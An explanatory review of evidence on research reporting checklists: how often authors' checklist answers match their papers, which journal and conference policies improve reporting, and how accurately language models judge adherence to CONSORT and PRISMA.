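CONSORT has separate versions, called extensions, for some kinds of trial, so the team first checked whether authors had chosen the right form. Six of the 12 trials needed an extension. Three were cluster trials, which randomise whole groups such as clinics; two were pragmatic trials, which test treatments under everyday conditions; and one tested a treatment other than a drug. The authors did not use the extension for any of the six, although all the extensions had been available for more than two years.

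For the other six trials, the team compared the form with the published paper on six items that matter for judging risk of bias: outcomes, the random sequence, allocation concealment, blinding, the flow of patients, and losses and exclusions. They used the CONSORT manual to decide what each item required. They called an entry partly consistent if some detail was missing or the information was somewhere other than where the authors had said. Only one of the six papers was fully consistent on every item.

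The worst problems concerned the random sequence and allocation concealment. In one trial, the authors claimed to have reported concealment. They wrote that they had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one "blindly" for each participant. Readers can't tell whether the researchers could have put a card back and drawn another. In another paper, a nurse "randomly opened a preformed envelope", but the authors didn't explain how the contents of the envelopes were decided. Like many of the Chinese authors whom Wu and colleagues telephoned, these authors may have thought they had described randomisation.

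The checklist's wording may also have misled some authors. The item on blinding began "If done", so authors who had run an unblinded trial could conclude that they had nothing to report. Blanco and colleagues suggest deleting the phrase, because readers also need to know who was not blinded.

Twelve papers are far too few to estimate how often a paper has the right form and no mismatch. One of the 12 did (8%), but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. Among the six papers with the right form, one had no mismatch, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 64%. A single shortfall was enough to count against a paper, so most individual entries may have been correct. The sample does show that mismatches can get past editors and reviewers, even at journals that publish the forms.

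There is even less evidence for animal research. For *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023), Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues read a random sample of 250 papers from 2018 that had at least one author at a Danish university. In 18, the authors stated that they had complied with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Only three supplied a checklist. One was the ARRIVE form, one covered only ARRIVE's items on methods, and one was a journal's own form that referred authors to ARRIVE.

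Here too, the forms did not match the papers. Authors had marked the animals' health and checks on their welfare as "not relevant", or had given no information about them. Every live animal is in some state of health, so "not relevant" is hard to defend. Kousholt and colleagues suspect that the authors had spent very little time on the form or knew little about animal welfare. They also conclude that submitting a checklist will not improve full compliance, but three forms are too few to support that.

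### Claims and decisions at a cancer journal

The *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* asked authors at submission only whether they had used a reporting guideline to prepare the manuscript and, if so, which one. Botos (2018), in *Reported use of reporting guidelines*, compared the answers for 2,209 submissions with reviewers' ratings and editors' decisions. Authors said they had used at least one guideline for 1,144 submissions (52%), but nobody checked whether they had.

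Reviewers could not see these answers when they rated the manuscripts. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating for adherence was 3.1 when authors claimed to have used a guideline and 2.9 when they did not. For clarity of presentation, the average was 3.3 in both groups.

The difference in adherence is small, and the scale makes it hard to interpret. A rating of "fair" counted as one point, "poor" as two and "not applicable" as zero. If no guideline suited a manuscript, its authors would probably answer no and its reviewers would probably choose "not applicable". That would lower the average for authors who answered no, even if they had reported their work well.

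Botos found no association between authors' claims to have used a guideline and editors' decisions. Authors had made the claim for 53% of the rejected submissions and 49% of the rest. (The published counts conflict. They leave only 39 claimed users among the submissions not rejected, but the article lists 50 for STROBE alone.) The editors rejected 94% of submissions, most of them before peer review, so claiming to have used a guideline, truthfully or not, made little difference to authors.

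### "Yes" and "no" at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, some of which also require checklists. NeurIPS, a leading conference, made a checklist compulsory in 2019. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to questions about their models, data and experiments, at submission and again for the final version.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors said they had supplied code at submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Some of the unconfirmed claims may still have been true, because reviewers can miss a link. Reviewers who knew that code was available looked at it in fewer than half of cases (2,255 of 5,298).

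Authors also often answered "not applicable." For 36% of submissions, they said error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, did not apply, though for 87% they said they had clearly defined the measures or statistics used to report results. Theoretical papers account for some of the 36%, but only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Pineau and colleagues say their study left open how accurate the answers were.

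Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences held in 2020 and 2021 on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each piece of information on the checklist, but they did not have to include it. They answered yes 63% of the time.

Papers with more yes answers generally had higher acceptance rates, except when every answer was yes. Authors answered yes to every question for 664 submissions (6%), and these had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered yes just to get through the form. They infer that reviewers judged the papers and not the answers. That would also explain the general trend if better papers contain more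 of the information on the checklist.

Authors said they had linked to their code in 46% of submissions. Magnusson and colleagues did not open the links, but they estimate that the true figure may be about 33%, based on the share of claims that reviewers had confirmed at NeurIPS. This estimate is rough because it uses data from another conference and treats every unconfirmed claim as false. Comments on the forms also show that among authors who planned to release their code later, some answered yes, some no and some "not applicable".

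Authors can also truthfully answer yes while sharing less than a reader expects. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, point out that some authors release the code for running a finished model but not the code that trained it, and that the released code often covers only some of the experiments. They also found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, including NeurIPS. This shows that code sharing can decline even where authors must fill in a checklist, though it isn't evidence of false answers, since authors can truthfully answer no.

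In 2025, EMNLP, an NLP conference, published the checklist forms for its accepted papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of these forms, which cover ethics as well as methods. In 15.5% of the forms from the main track, authors contradicted themselves. For example, some said they had not used or created any code, data or models, then said they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6% for all forms, which doesn't match the 15.5% and 18.1% that the text gives for the two tracks.) Most of these authors apparently knew that the forms would be public, but this did not prevent careless answers.

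Authors who answered no were supposed to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of 2,074 explanations as inadequate because they had ten words or fewer. That is too harsh, because a short explanation can be enough. One example they print, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words. About 10% of the explanations were blank, which is a better measure of how often authors made no effort.

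Jinnath and Zhao found that some of the sections authors cited for their yes answers did not contain the information, though they did not check this systematically. When asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, some authors cited a limitations section that covered only technical details.

### Why authors tick boxes

Authors' complaints about checklists come mainly from users of GoodReports, a website that recommends a reporting guideline and provides its checklist. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021, *GoodReports*) emailed a survey to 10,729 authors whom a manuscript-checking service had referred to the site, many of them while submitting to *BMJ Open*. Only 623 (6%) replied, and they were probably more interested in checklists than most authors. Even so, 176 of the 599 who rated the checklist's usefulness gave it 7 out of 10 or less, and 159 explained their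 low rating. One wrote, "Nobody asked me to do a checklist," but more common complaints were that the checklist was too long (39%), confusing (32%) or irrelevant to the author's work (31%).

Finding the right checklist can also be difficult. The website recommends one based on authors' answers to questions about their study. Struthers and colleagues compared its recommendations for 100 manuscripts with their own and disagreed with 27. The six sets of authors who overlooked a CONSORT extension may not have known it existed.

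Authors also get the form late. If the knee trial's author reads the item on concealment on the day she submits, and realises that the random list hung on the office wall, she can no longer hide it. She can admit the fault and risk rejection, or she can enter the number of a page that mentions envelopes. Struthers and colleagues conclude that authors need reporting guidance early in the writing process, but by then the ward has already assigned the patients.

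An author may also doubt that anyone will read her answers. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers in 2019 said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission. At two of the NLP conferences, 77% of reviewers found them at least somewhat useful, so some reviewers read them. Blanco and colleagues suspect that a completed form can falsely reassure editors and reviewers, but they inferred this from mismatches in published papers and did not observe editors at work.

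Organisers can easily penalise a missing form, but a false answer is much harder to catch. Under the NeurIPS instructions that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reproduces, papers without the checklist "will be desk rejected" (rejected without review), but authors may answer "no" with a proper justification. Sometimes, as with invented data, the paper alone is not enough to expose a false "yes". *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the form "verifies intention, not execution". A language-model assistant that NeurIPS tested in 2024 can't check whether authors did what they reported either, because it compares the answers only with the paper's text.

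Authors may overestimate how much a truthful no hurts their chances of acceptance. At the NLP conferences, 28.9% of the submissions whose authors neither shared their new data nor described how they had collected it were still accepted, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. The gap may also reflect other weaknesses in those papers. But an author who doesn't know these figures and expects nobody to check has a reason to answer yes even when the true answer is no.

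### Authors who revise their papers

Some authors use the checklist to improve their papers. In the GoodReports survey, 198 of the 267 people who answered a question about revisions (74%) said they had changed their manuscript after using it.

Struthers and colleagues also compared versions of 20 manuscripts from before and after their authors used the website. Only five of the later versions had more information in the methods section. On average, authors reported 57% of the necessary items before completing a checklist and 60% afterwards. The assessors knew which version was which, and the team had built the website, so any bias would probably have favoured the later versions.

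The 74% and the five in 20 may both be accurate. The assessors looked only at titles and methods sections, so they would have missed changes elsewhere. Authors may have counted small corrections as changes, and those who had revised their papers may have been more willing to answer the survey.

At this stage, authors can add only information that they or their colleagues still have. The knee trial's author can name the funder, or ask the statistician how she generated the random sequence and put the answer on page 6. But if nobody recorded why some patients dropped out, the checklist can only show the author that the information is missing.

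## Which journal requirements change what papers report

Authors who chose to use checklists from the GoodReports website added little to their methods sections. Journal editors have more leverage because they decide whether a paper is published. They can recommend a reporting guideline, ask authors for a completed checklist, have peer reviewers look for missing information, or delay acceptance until authors supply it. Recommending guidelines and asking for checklists have had small or uncertain effects. Reporting improved most at the Nature journals, where editors were closely involved.

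### Endorsing a guideline

Researchers have studied CONSORT far more than any other guideline. Turner and colleagues found 50 evaluations of how completely authors had reported 16,604 trials. In one comparison, they used 27 measures to compare trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT with trials in journals that did not: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four narrower questions about blinding, and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reporting on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

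The table gives the results for six items. A ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the trials in endorsing journals reported the item adequately.

| Item | Ratio (99% interval) | Trials compared |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
| How the researchers set the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
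| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

If 30% of trials in other journals described concealment adequately, a ratio of 1.81 would mean 54% did in endorsing journals, a big difference on an important item. The fifth significant result was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals. The result for scientific background is fragile, because its confidence interval widened to include no difference when Turner and colleagues left out evaluations that did not quite fit their definition of endorsement.

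None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. A journal that employs a statistician may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and would probably publish better-described trials even if it didn't. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that editorial policies differed in other ways, and that reporting may have improved over time regardless of endorsement. They also had to count a sentence in the instructions to authors and a compulsory checklist as the same policy, because they had too little information about what editors did with either. (Three of the five authors belonged to CONSORT's executive group, and a fourth worked for CONSORT as research staff.)

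There is much less evidence about guidelines other than CONSORT. Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014), in *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals’ endorsement*, looked for evaluations of 101 of them. They screened over 15,000 records and found 26 evaluations, covering nine guidelines, but could analyse the data from only 13 of those evaluations. Almost no item showed a significant difference between endorsing and non-endorsing journals. But half of the comparisons used 85 papers or fewer, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Stevens and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence is insufficient to tell whether endorsement works.

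A journal's endorsement of reporting guidelines can make authors more likely to name one without changing much else in what they report. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared papers on animal research in anaesthesia journals that did and did not endorse guidelines for such work. Authors named a reporting guideline in 59% of 41 papers in the endorsing journals and 0.8% of 241 papers in the others, but most reporting items did not differ significantly between the two groups. Authors in endorsing journals more often gave the total number of animals and less often gave the method of random assignment.

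Even explicit requirements may have little effect if nobody applies them. The American Physiological Society tightened its author instructions for the *Journal of Neurophysiology* in 2016 and again in 2018, after an audit found poor statistical reporting in the journal. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers that the journal published in 2019 and 2020. Several practices had stayed the same or worsened since the first audit. In 40% of the papers, for instance, authors did not state their threshold for statistical significance.

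### Asking authors for a completed checklist

Hair and colleagues tested the effect of requesting a checklist in a randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*. They divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research, submitted between March and June 2015, into two groups. Journal staff told authors in one group that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, with page numbers, before their manuscript could go forward, and handled the other manuscripts as usual. Authors, academic editors and reviewers did not know a trial was taking place.

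In practice, the checklist was optional. If authors ignored the request for it, staff asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the comparison group. (The trial's abstract gives 762, evidently with two digits swapped.) Staff removed any checklists from the accepted manuscripts, and trained assessors scored each manuscript without knowing its group.

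No manuscript in either group met the whole guideline, which is unsurprising given its length. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant sub-items in the comparison group and 39.5% in the checklist group, or about 14 and 15 out of 38. Only one sub-item improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, which covers details such as food, temperature and lighting. This description was adequate in 52.1% of comparison manuscripts and 74.1% of checklist manuscripts. The counts imply a gain of 22 percentage points, with a plausible range from 15 to 29.

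Authors may have improved their reporting of this sub-item because it is easy to fix. They can quickly get the lighting schedule from the animal house, and reporting it doesn't make the study look worse. But they can't add blinding to a finished experiment, and 19% of manuscripts in each group reported on blinded assessment.

Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist without compliance checks has "little or no impact". Their full results fit "little" better than "no", since reporting was better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 sub-items, worse on six and level on three, mostly by a few percentage points. In 42% of the checklist manuscripts and 29% of the others, authors said whether they had assigned animals at random. Hair and colleagues did not formally test that difference, and among so many sub-items a few will differ by chance. They designed the trial to detect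 large changes in individual sub-items, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. Asking for the checklist probably improved reporting slightly across the list, but by far less than an editor would want.

Only 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group lacked a completed form, and leaving them out made little difference, so authors who ignored the request can't explain the weak result. The request also lengthened the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office to nine days, compared with six for the others.

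### Giving the list to peer reviewers

Editors can instead ask reviewers to look for missing items, but many did not in the early 2010s. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a survey of health research journals, found that 46% of 41 sets of reviewer instructions mentioned reporting guidelines.

Two randomised trials suggest that giving reviewers a checklist has a modest effect at best. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested adding a reviewer with statistical expertise to ordinary peer review, and suggesting that the clinical reviewers use checklists such as CONSORT. The statistical reviewers improved the papers. Cobo and others (2011) ran a second trial at a journal that endorsed no guidelines. According to Stevens and colleagues, manuscripts were better if reviewers had used reporting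 guidelines.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later meta-analysis, is less encouraging. It pooled two checklist trials that one team ran at the journal *Medicina Clínica*, apparently the same two. Across 152 manuscripts, final quality was 0.19 standard deviations higher when reviewers used a checklist, with a plausible range from 0.22 lower to 0.61 higher. If quality scores follow a bell curve, an average manuscript would move from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, though the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a rise to about the 73rd. Results from 152 manuscripts at one journal can't rule out a useful effect, although the meta-analysis describes this as no effect.

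*Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* is the protocol for a larger trial in which reviewers receive a short explanation of ten CONSORT items, chosen because they are important and often badly reported. Assessors then count how many of the ten appear in the published article. Checking specific items is a better test than asking whether a manuscript improved overall, because readers can see which items changed. The planned minimum was 83 published articles in each group.

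Training may make reviewers better at finding gaps in reporting. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers received training and an online tool based on CONSORT, then assessed reports of randomised trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process. This doesn't show that papers improve as a result, since someone must still get the missing facts from the authors. The study recommends testing the new process before journals adopt it.

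### Editors who insist on an answer

The Nature journals made a checklist compulsory in May 2013. Authors had to state whether they had randomised the animals, blinded the researchers, calculated the sample size in advance and excluded any animals, and where the manuscript covered each point. Two studies found large improvements in reporting afterwards.

*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a journal of similar standing that recommended reporting much the same information but required no checklist. The study took 20 animal studies from each journal in early 2013 and 20 more from each in early 2015. In *Nature*, the share of papers that said whether the researchers had randomised rose from 15% to 85%. The share that said whether they had used blinding rose from 35%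 to 100%, and the share that explained how they had set the sample size rose from 5% to 75%. In *Cell*, reporting of blinding rose from 5% to 30%, reporting of randomisation fell from 5% to zero, and no paper in either year explained how the researchers had set the sample size.

Without the comparison with *Cell*, Han and colleagues might also have credited the checklist with changes that were happening anyway. In the two journals together, the share of papers that gave the animals' sex rose from 48% to 78%, but the researchers found no sign that the checklist was responsible.

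*Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* compared about 440 papers from the Nature journals with a similar number from other publishers, matched by topic and date. A researcher blacked out names and dates to make it harder for assessors to tell which papers came before the change. The table gives the results for animal experiments. The "mentioned it" columns include papers whose authors said they had not taken the measure.

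| Measure | Nature journals, reported taking it: before → after | Nature journals, mentioned it: before → after | Other journals, mentioned it: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (method given) | 2% → 11% | 10% → 68% | 6% → 12% |
| Blinding | 4% → 23% | 6% → 63% | 2% → 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 2% → 15% | 4% → 64% | 1% → 3% |

Most of the improvement came from papers that mentioned a measure without reporting that the researchers had taken it. After the change, 117 papers addressed sample size calculations, but 90 of them did not report doing one. Han and colleagues likewise found that, of the *Nature* papers that complied with the checklist, 47% reported that the researchers had not randomised and 55% that they had not blinded.

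Admitting that an experiment was not blinded helps readers, who would otherwise have to guess whether to discount the result. Han and colleagues point out that these admissions also suggest that many authors answered honestly, since a dishonest author could have claimed to have blinded. But a reader who sees only that 63% of papers met the requirement to report on blinding may wrongly assume that 63% of the experiments were blinded.

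In the Nature journals, none of the 203 papers from before the change met all four requirements, and 31 of the 189 later papers did (16%, with a plausible range from 12% to 23%). (The abstract gives the number of later papers as 181, but 31 is 16.4% of 189.) In the other journals, one paper met all four before the change and one afterwards. The later Nature papers met the requirement on excluded animals least often. Only 58 of the 189 did, so no more than 31% could have met all four, even with perfect reporting on the other three.

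Papers from the Nature journals also improved less when the research used cells and tissues instead of live animals. Only 3% of these cell and tissue papers met all four requirements after the change.

### Why the Nature checklist worked better

The length of the lists and the strictness of the scoring only partly explain the different results at *PLOS ONE* and the Nature journals. Both sets of assessors recorded whether authors had said anything about random assignment, which allows a rough comparison. The share of papers that did rose from 10% to 68% at the Nature journals, while at *PLOS ONE* it was 13 percentage points higher with the request than without it.

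Hair and colleagues suggest that editors' involvement explains the difference. At the Nature journals, the checklist was part of a wider policy with a lot of editorial involvement, whereas at *PLOS ONE* nobody read the completed forms. This is the most plausible explanation, because authors have a strong reason to return to a question they left blank if an editor asks again before accepting the paper, and no reason to if they hear nothing.

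Apart from editorial checking, the two checklists also differed in how they asked their questions. On the ARRIVE form, an author who had not randomised the animals could just enter the number of the page that described the groups. On the *Nature* checklist, authors had to say whether they had randomised, which is harder to avoid answering. Authors may also try harder to get into *Nature* than into *PLOS ONE*, which publishes tens of thousands of papers a year.

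The timing of the checklist could also matter, but accounts of it conflict. According to the larger *Nature* study, authors completed the form while revising their manuscripts, when acceptance was close and they had most reason to cooperate. Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with editors, say that *Nature* required it before peer review and again with every revision. If they are right, authors at *Nature* and *PLOS ONE* first encountered the checklist at about the same stage.

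Hair and colleagues randomised manuscripts, so chance is the only likely alternative explanation for a difference between their groups. The Nature studies compared papers from before and after a change, so something else at the Nature journals may have contributed to the improvement, such as reviewers becoming more alert to these issues. Outside trends probably don't account for most of the improvement, because it was large and didn't occur at other journals.

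We also don't know how strictly the Nature editors enforced their rule. After the change, roughly a third of the papers still contained nothing on randomisation, and the same was true of blinding and of sample size. The assessors did not have the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether editors had let incomplete checklists through or had accepted statements that the assessors judged too vague. Both are likely, given the mismatches that Blanco and colleagues found.

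A cleaner test would ask every author for the same checklist and randomise only the checking. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* did nearly that at *BMJ Open*. It excluded manuscripts submitted without a CONSORT checklist, then randomly assigned 24 trial reports to an extra editorial check or to the usual process. Of the 62 manuscripts screened, *BMJ Open* rejected 34 without peer review and six more after the first round. That left nine revised manuscripts in each group, enough for only a rough estimate of what the extra check adds. Nineteen of the 24 manuscripts needed at least one CONSORT extension, so checkers have to know more than the main checklist.

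Checking also takes staff time. *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on animal research when its trial began. If a check took an hour, those papers would occupy about three people full time, and checking manuscripts that the journal later rejected could double the work. A publisher could afford this, but the money would have to come from fees or subscriptions that now cover other things. A shorter list would cost less. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with the few items that matter most, partly because even trained assessors often disagreed about the rest.

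### Whether authors who know the list design better studies

Supporters of checklists hope they will improve experiments as well as make papers more complete. A researcher who knows that a journal will ask about blinding may arrange for it before the experiment begins. Han and colleagues make this argument for the Nature checklist, which was available online to anyone planning a study.

Supporters of mandatory reporting checklists point to the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. Hospitals that adopted it had fewer complications and deaths. But a surgical team confirms the items aloud during the operation, while there is still time to find a missing swab or give an antibiotic. An author who completes a reporting checklist at submission finished the experiment months earlier. The comparison therefore supports using a checklist when a laboratory plans an experiment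 much more than requiring one when a journal receives the paper.

Some figures in the larger Nature study look like evidence of better design. For example, the share of papers that reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. But all the later papers reached the journals within 18 months of the new policy, so researchers had probably done many of the experiments before they heard of it. Some of them must have already been blinding their assessors and mentioned it only when they had to fill in the form, as the cancer trialists did with allocation concealment. The study describes the improvements in design as "much more modest" than those in reporting, and its data can't show how much of that modest improvement was real.

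One item may have changed what researchers did. Mycoplasma are bacteria that often contaminate laboratory cell cultures and can distort results. Before the change, one of 97 relevant papers in the Nature journals reported a recent test for them. Afterwards 33 of 127 did (26%), while the share in other journals stayed at 1%. This test, unlike randomisation, can still be done after the experiment if the cells are in the freezer, so some authors may have run it because it was on the checklist. Others probably tested routinely and had never thought it worth mentioning.

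None of this tests whether a checklist leads to better studies. Hair and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues based their main results on what papers report. Nine of the 26 evaluations that Stevens and colleagues collected also rated the quality of the studies' methods, but their instruments and the kinds of research they covered differed too much for the reviewers to combine the ratings. Even combined, the ratings would still have had the weakness of judging how a study was done from its paper.

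To learn whether the list improves design, researchers would need to follow authors to their next study. The *PLOS ONE* trial is well suited to this because it randomly assigned which of about 1,700 sets of authors received the ARRIVE checklist. A follow-up could compare the two groups' later animal experiments, using plans or laboratory records written before the results were known. If those who had received the checklist planned to randomise and blind more often, the request would have had a benefit that their first papers could not show. Hair and colleagues suspect that submission is too late to begin. They cite evidence that researchers who leave such measures out of their applications to use animals also tend to leave them out of the published paper.

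## Checking adherence with language models

A journal the size of *PLOS ONE* would need about three full-time staff to check its animal studies against a reporting checklist. A language model can compare a paper with a checklist in a few minutes for less than a dollar, so several teams have tested whether models could take over the work. In the largest tests, most models were good at recognising reported information but much worse at noticing omissions, which are mainly what editors need the check to find.

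### How a model checks an item

In the most careful version, the model receives the paper, one checklist item and the guidance on that item. It returns a verdict, such as "reported", "missing" or "not applicable", with the passage that supports it. For the knee trial, the item would be CONSORT's on allocation concealment, and the guidance would include the manual's warning that "sealed envelopes" alone is too vague. If the model returns "reported" and quotes a sentence about opaque, numbered envelopes, an editor can confirm the verdict in seconds. If it quotes a sentence about a computer-generated list, the editor can see that the passage describes how the random sequence was generated instead of how it was concealed. Many researchers use a cheaper version, in which one request covers the whole checklist and the model gives a short reason for each verdict.

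To test a model, researchers compare its verdicts with those of trained human raters. Sensitivity is the share of reported items that the model marks as reported. Specificity is the share of missing items that it marks as missing. Suppose a model checks ten papers against 30 items each, with these invented results:

| | Raters found it reported | Raters found it missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered "reported" | 190 | 50 |
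| Model answered "missing" | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%, and specificity is 50 ÷ 100, or 50%. The model agrees with the raters on 240 of the 300 items, so its accuracy is 80%, but a program that answered "reported" every time would still reach 67%. An editor who queried only the 60 items the model marked as missing would overlook 50 of the 100 gaps the raters found.

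### Sixteen models and CONSORT

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 150 trial reports published between 2020 and 2025. Two methodologists had judged each report's adherence to the 37 sub-items of the 2010 checklist, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements.

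Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models overall, gave the same verdict as the experts on 80.6% of items. But a program that passed every item would have agreed with the experts on 69.7%, because they judged that share of items adequately reported. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was at most 0.28.

He and colleagues also gave each model an F1 score for missing items. F1 combines the share of gaps that a model finds with the share of its "missing" verdicts that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.385. A model would get that score if it found 38.5% of the gaps and was right in 38.5% of the cases it flagged. GPT-4o scored 0.166. (The study's headline figure, an average across all three verdicts, is 0.634 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That can't be right, because its scores for the separate verdicts average 0.617 at most.)

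The answer format may have made the models look worse at finding gaps than they were. In the study by He and colleagues, the models were told to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, so any item that a model overlooked counted as a pass. Asking the models to judge every item would have prevented this.

The most common error was to answer "not applicable" when the paper didn't mention something, such as a change to the methods after the trial began. A typical model's explanation was that the paper described no important changes, so the item did not apply. He and colleagues count this as wrong because they treat the omission itself as a reporting failure. Human raters also disagree about such cases, so some of these errors reflect a disputed scoring rule more than poor reading.

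In another common error, models cited a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it. Editors especially need help checking concealment because it was among the items that papers most often reported badly, with 62% falling short.

### Ten models and PRISMA 2020

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested models on systematic reviews from emergency medicine and rehabilitation journals that human raters had already scored. Ten models first received the text of ten reviews, with and without the PRISMA checklist. Their average accuracy was 45% without the checklist and about 79% with it.

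This improvement came from giving the models the wording of the items. Without it, they presumably had to recall from training what an item such as 13c requires. Kataoka and colleagues describe the improvement as the benefit of a structured checklist, but the structure made no measurable difference. Plain text worked as well as JSON, XML or Markdown, formats that mark up the parts of a document.

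With the checklist, accuracy on the same ten reviews ranged from 70.6% for GPT-4o to 82.8% for Grok-4-fast. The models differed much more in how strict they were. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 33.9%, so it missed about two thirds of the gaps. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 85.7%. With the invented counts above, GPT-5 would find about 86 of the 100 gaps but raise about 46 needless queries.

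In the study by Kataoka and colleagues, sensitivity measures how well a model recognises information that is present, and the models with the highest sensitivity tended to overlook the most omissions. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that high-sensitivity models such as GPT-4o may suit a first screening because they would miss fewer items, but this advice is wrong for an editor who is looking for omissions.

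The team then ran one high-sensitivity model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 rehabilitation reviews. It had 78.2% accuracy, 95.1% sensitivity and 49.3% specificity. Results varied greatly between items.

| PRISMA item | Reviews that lacked it | Gaps the model noticed |
|---|---|---|
| How the authors tabulated or displayed results (13c) | 92 | 0 |
| Other variables for which they sought data (10b) | 75 | 0 |
| Outcomes for which they sought data (10a) | 68 | 0 |
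| Sources searched (6) | 52 | 3 |
| Excluded studies, with reasons (16b) | 101 | 78 |
| How they assessed the certainty of the evidence (15) | 76 | 73 |

Almost every review mentions its outcomes somewhere, and the model apparently counted any mention as adequate, while the raters required a full list with definitions. A review that never assessed the certainty of its evidence usually contains nothing that the model could mistake for such an assessment. Specificity was therefore lowest for items that authors tend to report in part, and these are also the items for which human raters have to choose between a strict rule and a lenient one.

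Qwen3-Max also made the opposite mistake, marking data availability as missing in 55 of the 91 reviews that reported it and protocol amendments as missing in 50 of the 58 that reported them.

These errors raise the total score. The human raters found about 63% of all items reported, and at its measured error rates Qwen3-Max would mark about 79% as reported. According to Kataoka and colleagues, *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, a 2025 test of four free chatbots, also found that models overestimated adherence to PRISMA, by 23% to 30%. But they say that *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* found the opposite pattern for trials, with high specificity and lower sensitivity. An editor therefore can't assume that a model will overestimate adherence, and has to test the particular model and instructions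 on papers that people have already scored.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Checking one review took half a minute to five minutes and cost 0.2 to 60 cents. At the highest price, a journal could check 5,000 papers for about $3,000.

### Newer models and narrower questions

Developers have since released stronger models, which may detect more omissions. Kataoka and colleagues added two that came out during their study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Both were about 80% to 81% accurate on ten rehabilitation reviews, no better than the best of the older models.

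*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 20 immunology trials with the same instructions. Average adherence was 81% in GPT-4o's assessments, 64% in Gemini's and 55% in Claude's. With a pass mark of 90%, five papers would have passed with GPT-4o and none with Gemini or Claude.

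No human scored the 20 papers, so nobody can tell which model was most accurate. The scoring rule may also have widened the gap between models, because an item that a model judged not applicable earned zero points. The models disagreed most about the item on why a trial ended or stopped early, which some raters would call not applicable to a trial that ran to its planned end. Even so, the same paper's score could fall by 26 points if a journal switched from one model to another.

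Asking narrower questions may help more than using a newer model. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) split the checklist items for trial protocols and reports into 119 questions, each about one element, such as whether the authors state where readers can find the protocol. A smaller model trained for the task first picks out the relevant sentences, and GPT-5 then answers the question from those sentences alone.

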